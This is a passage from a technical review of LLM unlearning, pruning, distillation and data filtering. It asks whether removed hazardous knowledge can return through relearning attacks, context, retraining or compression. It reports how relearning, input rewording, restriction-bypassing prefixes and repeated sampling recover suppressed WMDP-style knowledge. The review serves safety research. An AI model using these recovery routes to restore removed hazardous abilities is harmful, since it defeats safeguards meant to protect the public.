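Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the internal activations instead, much as circuit breaking does. Write $r_\theta(x)$ again for the activations at a chosen layer, and $\theta_0$ for the original weights. The training minimises

$$\lVert r_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert r_\theta(x_k) - r_{\theta_0}(x_k)\rVert_2^2,$$

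where $u$ is a random direction, fixed in advance, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The first term drives the activations for forgotten text towards a meaningless target, and the second holds the activations for other text in place. The later layers then receive noise whenever the forbidden subject comes up.

This seems more like blocking access to knowledge than deleting it, and an experiment in *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with that. The experiment replaced the random direction with one that the model associates with truthful answers. Zephyr-7B's score on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, compared with 25.6% with a random direction, and the model also became more truthful on other questions. Apparently many strong signals can suppress the knowledge, as long as they overwhelm the original signal.

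*Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) introduces LOCUS, a method that aims to remove abilities more precisely. LOCUS pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swaps activations between the two to find the parts of the network that affect the answer. Within those parts, it removes the directions in which the paired activations differ, while preserving directions that other tasks use. Finally, it applies gradient training to only about 1% of the weights in those parts.

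### The wrapper hypothesis

Even before most of these methods existed, researchers suspected that such training hides abilities. In 2023, Jain and colleagues, in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied small models trained on artificial tasks, so that they knew which abilities each model had. Further training that seemed to remove an ability usually left it in place and added what they called a "wrapper", a small transformation on top of the old ability that changed the model's output. A little more training on a related task restored the ability.

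If unlearning works this way in large models, retraining only has to undo the wrapper and should be fast, whereas a model that has really lost the ability has to learn it again from the beginning. The relearning attack distinguishes the two cases by measuring how quickly retraining restores the ability.

Some of the internal evidence supports the wrapper hypothesis. Xu and colleagues found that after a single removal request, the activations in every layer of Yi-6B kept nearly the same structure, even though scores on the forgotten text had dropped. Heavier unlearning fits the hypothesis less well. In the run that never recovered, the activations had moved very far from their original positions and stayed far away after retraining.

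### Relearning as a measurement

In a relearning attack, the tester briefly retrains the model and repeats the same test questions at intervals, keeping those questions out of the training data. The share of the lost score recovered is the same ratio as $\rho(t)$ in the direct test of erosion, with training steps in place of interactions.

Das and Roy ran this test on Qwen3-8B with WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They trained each unlearned model on 100 biology examples that were separate from the test questions. The original model scored 64.8% on the biology questions.

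| Unlearning method | Before relearning | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 64.5% |
| Gradient difference | 40.7% | 49.8% | 58.2% | 62.1% | 64.1% |
| Misdirected representations | 42.3% | 48.2% | 55.6% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 51.2% | 58.4% |

All four models began within five points of one another. After 25 steps, the model unlearned by gradient ascent had regained 85% of what it had lost, while the LOCUS model had regained 25%. By step 100, the LOCUS model had regained 76%, so Das and Roy describe recovery as delayed rather than prevented.

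Das and Roy trained simple classifiers to pick out the right answer from the activations in each model's middle layers. For the model unlearned by gradient ascent, the classifiers were right about 68% of the time, although the model answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly. For the LOCUS model, they were right only 31.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. By that measure the knowledge was almost gone, yet a hundred examples restored most of the model's score. A simple classifier detects only knowledge that the activations represent in a simple form, so its failure is weak evidence that the knowledge is absent.

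A hundred examples are too few to teach a model much biology, but they might teach it how to handle the test. A comparison with a model that never knew the material would separate the two effects, but the LOCUS experiment doesn't include one. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) does. It uses invented authors from a benchmark called TOFU, so researchers can build a model that has certainly never read about them. The scores below are for Llama-3.2-1B and measure, from 0 to 1, how much of a memorised answer the model can still complete.

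| Model | Before relearning | After training on kept text | After training on forgotten text | After training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the forgotten authors | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.264 | 0.441 |
| Selective pruning (their own method) | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.201 |

The training barely changed the score of the model that had never seen the authors, so it was far too short to teach the answers. The same training raised the RMU model's score from 0.105 to 0.742. Nearly all of that rise must have come from information already in the weights, which makes this a clear case of suppression.

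### When resistance means collapse

A model that regains nothing after a relearning attack has not necessarily lost the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B and ran a relearning attack on eleven of the resulting models, using the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. Two RMU variants regained 27 and 30 percentage points. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and a third method regained between 0 and about 1 point, which could be mistaken for excellent removal.

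Their framework, TRIAGE, offers a way to check. For a body of text $C$ and each weight $\theta_i$, it computes

$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2,$$

where $L(x)$ is the model's prediction error on text $x$. The result shows how sensitive that error is to each weight. Ataee and Triantafillou compared these values before and after unlearning on three kinds of text: the forgotten subject, neighbouring subjects that the model should keep, and general text with no connection to either. RMU changed the values by 7% on the forgotten subject and 0.2% on general text. Gradient ascent changed them by 4% and 15%. It had done more to general text than to its target, and the model's perplexity on general text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, rose about a thousandfold. The model could not relearn biology in the time allowed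 because it could barely handle language.

Three other methods also showed almost no recovery, but because they had hardly changed the model. It still answered the hazardous questions, so there was no lost ability to recover.

Gradient ascent therefore looks easily reversible in the LOCUS experiment and irreversible in TRIAGE. The strength of the unlearning probably explains most of this difference. Das and Roy's version kept 87% of the model's general performance, while Ataee and Triantafillou's destroyed it. The two runs of Yi-6B support this explanation, since the same method produced opposite outcomes at different step sizes. A claim that a method resists relearning is therefore hard to interpret without the model's scores on general tasks.

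Some unlearning methods resist retraining and leave a usable model, though its general ability can suffer. *Distance Is Not Enough* describes a pruning method that zeroes the weights that matter more for forgotten text than for kept text. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, it lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score from 58.3% to 42.9%, and training on kept text did not bring the score back up. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge also fell, from 78.8% to 66.8%. Singh and colleagues report that their method, which trains the model towards a fixed reply such as "No idea", keeps its general quality and shows little recovery. Xu and colleagues also found a "seemingly irreversible" case, but the retraining used only kept or unrelated text, and the model's score on kept text had already fallen by about ten points or more. Developers can also produce a model that lacks the ability by training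 a fresh student on the unlearned model's outputs, or by leaving the material out of training from the start. In the 2025 Deep Ignorance experiments, leaving the material out withstood far more retraining than unlearning usually does.

### Tests that change only the input

Evidence from relearning attacks may not apply to a shop's unlearned assistant, because these attacks change the model's weights, while accumulated notes leave them fixed. With $f_\theta(x)$ again as the model's answer to $x$, a relearning attack shows that some small change $\Delta$ makes $f_{\theta_u + \Delta}(x)$ correct. Erosion through context instead requires some notes $c$ that make $f_{\theta_u}(c, x)$ correct with the weights as unlearning left them. The model has to process those notes through the same layers that unlearning disrupted.

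Fast relearning shows that the weights still contain an ability that notes might restore, but the objection is right that it doesn't show that any notes can. Showing that requires a test that changes only the input.

Xu and colleagues ran such a test on the version of Yi-6B that later recovered to 78.2%. With five examples from the forgotten text in its context, the model scored 0.01%. It scored at most 0.03% when they reworded the input or added a prefix meant to get around restrictions. Taken at face value, this strongly supports the shop, because the knowledge was clearly in the weights and no input the researchers tried could reach it.

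But this model had collapsed. A closely similar version scored zero on school maths problems and about 20% on five-option common-sense questions, no better than guessing. Unlearning had probably destroyed the model's ability to learn from examples in its context on any subject, so the first premise of the erosion argument fails for it. The same damage would make it useless for handling refunds. The result is therefore weak evidence about an unlearned assistant that still works.

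Tests on models in better condition gave different results. Zhang and colleagues tuned six unlearning methods to forget well while preserving other abilities, and applied them to three models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They then changed only the prompts and recovered, on average across the methods, 31% of the forgotten answers about a series of novels, 51% of those about news articles and 54% of those on the biology part of WMDP. The WMDP figure is the least reliable because its questions are multiple-choice, and repeated attempts sometimes succeed by luck. Luck helps much less with the open questions used for the other two figures.

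This shows that an input can reach suppressed knowledge in a usable model, but not that everyday notes would do so. The researchers used the original model to guide their changes and tried many versions of each prompt, and a refund assistant's customers can't deliberately do either. Sampling several answers to the unchanged question also recovered 15% to 34% of the forgotten material, depending on the benchmark. So an assistant that answers thousands of customers may occasionally produce a forgotten fact even when its memory is empty. A tester who asks each question once on the first day and once in the sixth month could mistake such a chance answer for a sign that the unlearning had eroded.

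Singh and colleagues tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They asked each question in up to 15 wordings, with and without three unrelated question-and-answer pairs in the context, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. The added pairs matter here because a refund assistant's context is full of unrelated questions and answers. Compared with asking once, this procedure raised the measured accuracy on supposedly forgotten facts by up to 43%. It also raised the original model's accuracy by 31%, which suggests that much of the increase comes from having more chances to be right. The 43% figure combines the effects of the rewording and the added pairs, so we can't tell from it what the pairs did alone.

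The added pairs might work by putting the model in the habit of answering. The small rise that Lin and colleagues saw in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, where the memory held nothing about the forgotten authors, could have the same cause. If so, a long record of helpful replies on any subject might slightly weaken some kinds of unlearning. None of these experiments tested a growing record, so they cannot show whether the effect increases with its length.

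### When a deployment's weights do change

The shop's objection no longer holds once somebody retrains the assistant. An owner might fine-tune it every few months on its own logs to teach it the house style and corrections from staff. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed do not change the weights, but for those that do, every round of training is a mild, unintended relearning attack. How much of the unlearned ability it restores should depend on what the logs contain.

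Xu and colleagues trained the collapsed version of Yi-6B on three kinds of text to compare their effects. They varied the amount of text, as a share of the size of the forgotten text, and then recorded the model's score on the forgotten text.

| Amount of training text | Forgotten text | Text meant to be kept | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
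| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

A small amount of the forgotten text restored more of the score than ten times as much unrelated text did, but the unrelated text eventually restored most of the score. Some of that recovery must be general repair, since a model whose language ability has been damaged will improve on nearly everything when it is given normal text again.

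Models that had not collapsed regained less from unrelated text. Xu and colleagues unlearned Llama-3-8B with a version of gradient difference that changes only the most influential weights. Its score on the forgotten text fell from 76.4% to 42.6%, and training on unrelated text raised it to 49.8%, recovering about a fifth of the loss. Qwen3-8B recovered about a sixth.

Training on text that the model was meant to keep can restore much more of the lost ability. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, RMU lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 58.3% to 47.9%. Training on kept text alone raised it to 55.2%, recovering 70% of the loss. In the experiment with the smaller model and the invented authors, training on kept text after RMU restored about as much as training on the forgotten text did.

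Chen, Hsieh and colleagues explain the differences by which weights the training data can move. In a layer that computes $y = Wx$, the gradient for a single weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the activation that the weight multiplies. If the training text never activates $x_j$, the gradient is zero and the weight stays where unlearning put it. RMU and gradient ascent spread their changes over many weights that ordinary text also uses, so ordinary training can undo part of them. Pruning aimed at weights that mostly serve the forgotten subject leaves less for ordinary training to undo. The explanation is approximate, as it considers one small step at a time, and it gives less protection once the training data includes the forgotten subject and activates those weights again.

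This makes the pasted leaflets the most dangerous part of the shop's logs. A few hundred conversations that quote dosing instructions would resemble the text in the first column of the Yi-6B table, while conversations about kettle refunds would resemble the text in the last. But all these experiments used benchmark text, and real logs would mix the two kinds of conversation in proportions that nobody has measured. Before training, the shop could remove every conversation that mentions medicines. That should slow the recovery considerably, but if the developer had used RMU, the remaining conversations might still restore part of the knowledge.

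Compressing a model is another routine change to the weights. Owners often store each weight with fewer digits to save memory, and Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which this alone restored knowledge targeted by several unlearning methods. Compression restored nothing in the collapsed Yi-6B. But because it can undo unlearning in other cases, tests of the full-size model may not apply to the compressed version a developer ships.

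## What distilled, pruned and specialised models lose and keep

Unlearning edits a general model that already has the unwanted ability. A developer can instead build a narrow model in three main ways. Training from scratch uses only text from the job. Pruning deletes weights from a general model that seem unnecessary for the job. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a general teacher model, often on text from the job alone. Developers also combine these methods, for instance by pruning a model and using the smaller copy as the student.

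A model built in any of these ways may know little about medicines but could still learn from its context. The first premise of the erosion argument concerns this ability to learn, not what the model already knows.

### Why narrow training from scratch can fail

Training a refund assistant on refunds alone can fail, though it seems the surest way to keep pharmacology out of the model. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) uses a small artificial task to show why. Each input is a string of 64 bits and four switches, and each switch is assigned four of the bits, with no overlap. When one switch is on, the network must determine whether the number of ones among that switch's four bits is odd or even. When all four are on, it must do the same for their 16 bits combined.

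The researchers trained forty networks on the 16-bit problem alone, and none solved it within two billion examples. They trained another forty on an equal mixture of the 16-bit problem and the four small ones. Of these, 27 solved the 16-bit problem, typically within 200 million examples, although it made up only a fifth of the examples.

The small problems probably serve as stepping stones. Let $p_i$ be 1 if the bits of switch $i$ contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The answer to the large problem is then

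$$p_1 \oplus p_2 \oplus p_3 \oplus p_4,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network that can already compute the four small answers only has to combine them, which is far easier than finding a pattern across 16 bits at once.

Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and point out that self-driving cars do well without training on broad text. But refund work looks more like the bit problem, because it requires a broad grasp of language. A model might need very many refund conversations to learn from them alone what it would learn quickly from general text.

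### What pruning leaves behind

If narrow skills need broad training, a developer could train broadly and then delete the surplus. The method of Michaud and colleagues gives each removable part $g$ of the network, such as a neuron, the score

$$s_g = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta) - L(\theta_{-g})\big]\Big|,$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the network's error on the wanted task and $L(\theta_{-g})$ is its error with that part switched off. The parts with the lowest scores go first.

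Pruning would remove an unwanted skill perfectly if each skill had its own neurons. The researchers tested it on networks that had learned two separate composite skills, pruning them as far as they could without permanently losing the one they wanted to keep. A little retraining often brought back part of the other skill as well. How entangled the two skills were depended on the network's random starting weights. Training on the wanted skill with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero worked better. After that training, the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

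They also pruned the language model Llama-3.2-1B to specialise it in Python code. After some retraining on Python, removing random parts of the model worked about as well as removing the parts with the lowest scores. Apparently, the model's Python ability isn't confined to a distinct set of neurons that pruning could keep. For a given model size and amount of training data, pruning and retraining produced a better Python model than distillation or training from scratch.

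So the efficient way to build a narrow model is to start from a general model's weights, which may hold more than the job needs. We don't know how much more in this case, because the researchers tested the pruned language models only on Python.

### Identical outputs, different weights

Distilling a model into a newly initialised student model avoids inheriting the old weights. The clearest evidence that this matters comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, with the aim of removing its Korean ability. They also trained an "oracle" model of the same design on only the English text. Because the oracle never saw the Korean text, it shows what perfect removal would look like.

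They then trained two students to imitate the oracle on both languages. One student was the bilingual model, and the other started from random weights. At each position in a text, the training reduced the difference between the oracle's probabilities $p$ for the next token and the student's probabilities $q$, measured as

$$\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over all possible tokens. The measure is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and for both students it fell nearly to zero. On such text the two students and the oracle therefore behaved almost identically, and all three were bad at Korean.

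In a relearning attack of 500 training steps on Korean, the student that had once known Korean recovered it quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. A second experiment found the same pattern in models with 300 million weights that were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

Most unlearning methods try to make a model's outputs match those of a model that never saw the material. The bilingual student matched them almost exactly and still had its Korean in suppressed form. A better training target would not have helped, because the problem was in the weights that training started from.

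### Distilling a model after unlearning

In practice nobody has an oracle, because building one means filtering all the training data and retraining from scratch. Lee and colleagues instead used ordinary models unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes next-token probabilities as even as possible on the forgotten text. They then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialised student with the same architecture.

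The developers distilled the student on the original training data, including the Korean text. But the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, which contained almost nothing useful on Korean text. The developers therefore had to label only the small sample used for unlearning, less than 0.01% of the training data, whereas data filtering requires a decision about every document.

All the students relearned the removed ability more slowly than their teachers did, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. The weakest case was RMU in arithmetic. Its teacher scored 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the teacher with evened-out probabilities. Students copy their teacher's outputs, including any trace of the removed ability left in them.

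Some uses of distillation for unlearning lack this benefit. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) starts with a model prompted to respond as if it had never known the Harry Potter books. It then trains a student, the same model without the prompt, to reproduce the resulting preferences among likely next tokens. Deleting the prompt cannot undo this training. But the student starts with knowledge of the books in its weights, just as the bilingual student started with Korean, so the knowledge is probably suppressed rather than absent.

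A student that starts from a general model can also pick up things its training text does not appear to contain. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained a teacher on school science questions and had it write sequences of numbers. A small Qwen model trained on those numbers rose from 50.0% to 56.3% on other questions from the same collection. When it was trained on numbers from a teacher without the science training, its score fell to 47.4%. The effect is unreliable, since two Gemma students barely changed. Still, a developer can't guarantee that a refund model is narrow just by checking that every training conversation is about refunds.

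### Buying robustness with computing time

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training the original model. Lee and colleagues looked for a compromise and called it UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It damages the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them, and then repairs the damaged copy by distillation from the undamaged one. If $\theta_u$ are the weights after unlearning, the student starts from

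$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, $\alpha$ is the degree of damage from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the student starts from random weights.

With $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a noise value of 0.20, a weight of 0.50 becomes $0.4 \times 0.50 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.212$. Most of the change comes from shrinking the old weight, and in the experiments, too, $\alpha$ matters much more than $\beta$. The suppressed ability suffers the same damage as the others, but distillation then rebuilds only the abilities that the teacher's outputs still show.

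To measure the trade-off, the researchers placed each result on a scale between ordinary unlearning and data filtering:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where $P$ is a model's performance on the forgotten subject under a relearning attack. A value of 0 means that UNDO added nothing, and 1 means that it did as well as filtering. In the language experiment, robustness rose roughly in line with the computing time, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. In arithmetic, clear gains began at about $\alpha = 0.55$. At its strongest, UNDO matched filtering for 60 to 80% of the computing cost.

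### Whether this carries over to large models

The models in those experiments are tiny by current standards. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights, with the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP as the knowledge to remove. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration. However, other methods offered a similar balance between removal and general ability, and stronger damage proved too much to repair:

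| Damage $\alpha$ | Score on a broad knowledge test after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The test has four options per question, so a score of 25% is no better than guessing. The researchers blame the short repair for this result. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion Google used to train Gemma. The small language model needed about 35% of its original data at $\alpha = 0.6$. For Gemma, that share would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used. A large developer could afford that, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would work.

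A student that starts from random weights has no old abilities to uncover, so whatever it can do must come from its training. This is the main reason to expect robustness, and it applies at any size. However, size may change how much a teacher's outputs reveal. A large teacher might unlearn less completely, or show traces of the forgotten subject in text about neighbouring ones. Data filtering has the advantage of having been tested directly on models with 6.9 billion weights, in the Deep Ignorance experiments.

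Lee and colleagues tested their student models only by retraining them. They did not give the models a Korean phrasebook in context, so their results don't test the first premise of the erosion argument.

### Shrinking costs facts before it costs learning from context

The best-known evidence on that premise comes from pruning. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) removed growing shares of the weights from four models with 13 to 33 billion weights, without retraining them. They chose tasks that rely to different degrees on recalling what a model learned in training and on using information in the prompt, so that they could separate the two abilities.

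The model had to answer closed-book questions by recalling a fact, while open-book questions came with a passage that contained the answer. Because a model might ignore the passage and answer from memory, another test used passages that contradicted the true answer and counted only the passage's version as correct. In the hardest tasks, which involved no facts, the model read 32 examples, each pairing four whole numbers with a category, and had to classify a new set of numbers. The researchers randomly generated each rule linking numbers to categories, so the model could not have memorised it.

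| Task | Share of weights removed before accuracy fell by more than 5% |
|---|---|
| Closed-book questions, two sets | 30% and 40% |
| Open-book questions, two sets | 50% and 60% |
| Passages that contradict a known fact | 70% |
| Rules learned from 32 examples, three kinds | 60%, 60% and 70% |

The 5% is relative to the accuracy of the unpruned models, averaged over all four. Closed-book accuracy also fell more readily than open-book accuracy among models trained at different sizes. In one family, going from 30 to 13 billion weights lowered closed-book accuracy by more than 5%, but going from the largest model to one with 6.7 billion weights lowered open-book accuracy by only about 5%.

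Jin and colleagues conjecture that each independent fact needs its own storage, while many kinds of in-context learning could share one compact mechanism. If they are right, a developer who shrinks a general model to make it narrower mostly removes facts, which a memory full of documents can put back.

Other ways of compressing models also fit the pattern, though less clearly. *Beyond Variance* (2026) finds that a common method of simplifying a model's weight matrices preserves grammar but loses factual recall, and studies how to avoid that loss. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, narrowed the layers of two small Llama models. Their knowledge scores fell, while the share of instructions they followed rose from about 10% to 15% in one model and from 9% to 13% in the other. These gains started from a very low base and appeared under only one of four rules for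 choosing what to cut, while the other three rules ruined the model.

### Tests on small models since 2025

The models that Jin and colleagues pruned were still large for a cheap single-purpose assistant. Results for smaller models are mixed. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gave four models questions they had failed to answer unaided, along with a passage containing the answer. The model with 360 million weights got none right. The one with 1.5 billion got 10% right, and the one with seven billion got 14.6%, or about 21% with more lenient marking. Adding the passage also made the largest of the four fail 42% of the questions it had answered correctly without one.

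The experiment probably understates what small models can do, although its numbers, taken at face value, would refute the first premise for them. It picked passages because they contained the words of the answer, from a sample of about 2% of Wikipedia, so a passage that mentions 1945 could be paired with an unrelated question whose answer is 1945. The seven-billion-parameter model hedged or declined to answer in nearly a quarter of its failures, and that may often have been the right response. Discarding the 15% of passages that looked least relevant barely changed the results, but irrelevant passages could easily make up more than 15% of the total.

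Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and tested it in several languages on reading-comprehension questions whose passages contain the answer. Its accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. But when the researchers drew ten answers to each question instead of one, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Pruning had mostly lowered the right answer's rank from first to third or fourth.

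One worked example in the context repaired much of the damage. The example came from a different passage, so it could not reveal the answer.

| Language | Accuracy lost to pruning, no example | Accuracy lost to pruning, one example |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 12.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Russian | 14.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Swahili | 23.5 points | 5.5 points |

In this case, an ordinary piece of context restored a suppressed ability, with no attacker and no change to the weights. A refund assistant's memory would contain hundreds of worked examples. Wen and colleagues note that the example may only have shown the model what form of answer to give, which would limit the finding to abilities the model nearly has already. Smaller Qwen3 models also lost the ability to pick the right answer from a list, so there may be less for an example to restore.

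Distillation can damage the use of context too. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, a student with half as many layers. In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary", which it can work out from the sentence alone. GPT-2 was right 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 35.2%. In the other task, comparing numbers, the student kept most of the teacher's ability by doing the computation in an earlier layer. Both models are very small and date from 2019, so the results are weak evidence about current students, but developers can't assume that every way of using context survives distillation.

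### The distilled refund assistant

The result for the shop depends on the student's starting point. A student that starts from random weights and learns only from refund conversations might be a poor refund assistant, for the same reason the bit-string networks failed.

The engineer is more likely to start from a small general model, which is cheaper and works better. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) trains students of this kind on one domain and also tests their general knowledge, the comparison the shop would want. It gives an unpruned teacher the same narrow training to separate the effects of size and training. In one comparison, the training moved the model about twice as far from the original teacher's outputs as the pruning did. A student can therefore drift away from general use even if it is not much smaller than its teacher.

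Smaller distilled models still recall less. *Compression Through a Context Lens* (2026) tested Arabic legal models distilled from one teacher on questions without any supporting text. The teacher answered 77.2% correctly, while its students scored 76.6% at seven billion parameters, 73.6% at three billion and 52.8% at half a billion. The questions covered the students' own field, so the results show how much taught knowledge a small model can hold, but not how much it retains about other subjects.

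The student may also refuse less often than its teacher. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse whenever a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Students trained on the teachers' written answers inherited almost none of this behaviour, presumably because the trigger seldom appeared in the training text. A student could likewise fail to learn its teacher's refusal of medical questions if no customer in the refund conversations asks one. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) lists refusals among the differences that earlier work found between students and teachers, even when their headline scores match. The engineer could reduce the risk by adding off-topic questions, answered with refusals, to the training data.

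Whatever its starting point, the student must be able to apply a returns policy that it reads in its context. The shop could test whether that skill extends beyond refunds by pairing the invented supplement leaflet described earlier with an invented returns policy that requires the same reasoning. In both cases, the student would have to choose between two limits and compare a number with the one that applies. The policy might allow 30 days for unopened goods and 14 for opened ones, and the question would be about a kettle opened and returned after 20 days. The leaflet might allow adults four tablets a day and people over 65 only two, and the question would be about a 70-year-old who has taken three.

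If the student model can handle the refund policy but not the medicine leaflet, it has learned to read refund documents and little else, so the first premise would fail for medicines. If it can handle both, its lack of pharmacological knowledge protects the shop only until a leaflet enters its context.

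## When the context supplies information the model lacks

A leaflet can give the refund assistant knowledge that its developer removed or never put in. Shumailov and colleagues call both cases ununlearning. They use the tiger example mentioned earlier to argue that it can happen, and later experiments have tested parts of their argument.

### How a removed concept can be rebuilt

Shumailov and colleagues divide knowledge into axioms, which are the smallest units, and theorems, which combine them. Their example has six axioms and three theorems:

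$$\text{cat} = \text{ears} + \text{eyes} + \text{tail}$$
$$\text{tiger} = \text{cat} + \text{big} + \text{striped}$$
$$\text{zebra} = \text{big} + \text{striped} + \text{gallops}$$

Suppose a developer forbids tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model can still end up reasoning about tigers if four premises hold.

1. The concept is a combination of simpler parts.
2. Permitted concepts need the same parts, so the developer has to keep them.
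3. Somebody describes the combination in the context.
4. The model can reason with a combination that it has only just read about.

Given the second premise, the developer has no good option. Removing "striped" as well would make it harder for the model to rebuild the concept of a tiger, but the model would then fail on zebras. The developer of the refund assistant has the same problem, because reading the supplement leaflet described earlier takes the same reasoning as reading the returns policy.

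Developers would also find it hard to predict what the remaining parts make possible. Six axioms can be combined in $2^6 - 1 = 63$ ways, and the example includes only three of them. A real model has vastly more than six axioms, so no developer could check every concept that harmless knowledge might produce.

The fourth premise is in-context learning, and Shumailov and colleagues concede that a description alone is not enough for every task. Their tiger example suits the argument unusually well because the parts define a tiger completely, and a short definition may be enough to rebuild a concept like that. An arbitrary fact, such as the maximum dose of a particular tablet, has to be stated in the context, because a model can understand "tablet", "day" and "adult" and still have no way to derive the number.

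The argument also applies to a model that never saw the data, since it has the same parts. Such a model automatically meets the field's strictest standard, exact unlearning, which requires a model to be indistinguishable from one trained without the unwanted material. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even perfect unlearning is not enough and that developers also need to filter requests and replies. They expect those filters to be imperfect too, partly because the same request can be acceptable in one context and not in another.

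### Models that never learned the subject

The main test of this conclusion used models whose developers had left a subject out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, intending them to learn ordinary biology but not the specialised knowledge that the biology part of WMDP tests.

The researchers compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter removed all flagged documents, which were 8% of the main training stage and 9% of a shorter final stage. Their weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it used a small classifier to recheck flagged documents and kept about half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required. All the models had the same design and were trained on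 the same amount of text, so differences in their scores should come from the filtering.

| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, options hidden | Broad knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing scores 25% on all three tests. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full benchmark, so the multiple-choice column leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In the next column, the model does not see the options, and its answer is the option it gives the highest probability. The filtered models score close to guessing on this test, and they lost little general knowledge. Further practice on multiple-choice questions raised the scores of both filtered and unfiltered models by about two points, so unfamiliarity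 with the format probably did not cause the gap between them.

O'Brien and colleagues then ran a relearning attack of up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers on the filtered subject, far longer than the attacks on unlearned models described earlier. The filtered models improved but remained below the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking, applied to an unfiltered model for comparison, failed after a small part of this training. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training data than computing time.

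Their test with harmless text is more relevant to a shop that retrains its assistant on its own logs. Training on Wikipedia articles did not improve the filtered models' scores on the missing subject, whereas circuit breaking again failed quickly. Models treated with RMU could also regain much of the forgotten knowledge from training on permitted text alone. A filtered model has little hidden knowledge that training on conversations about kettles could restore.

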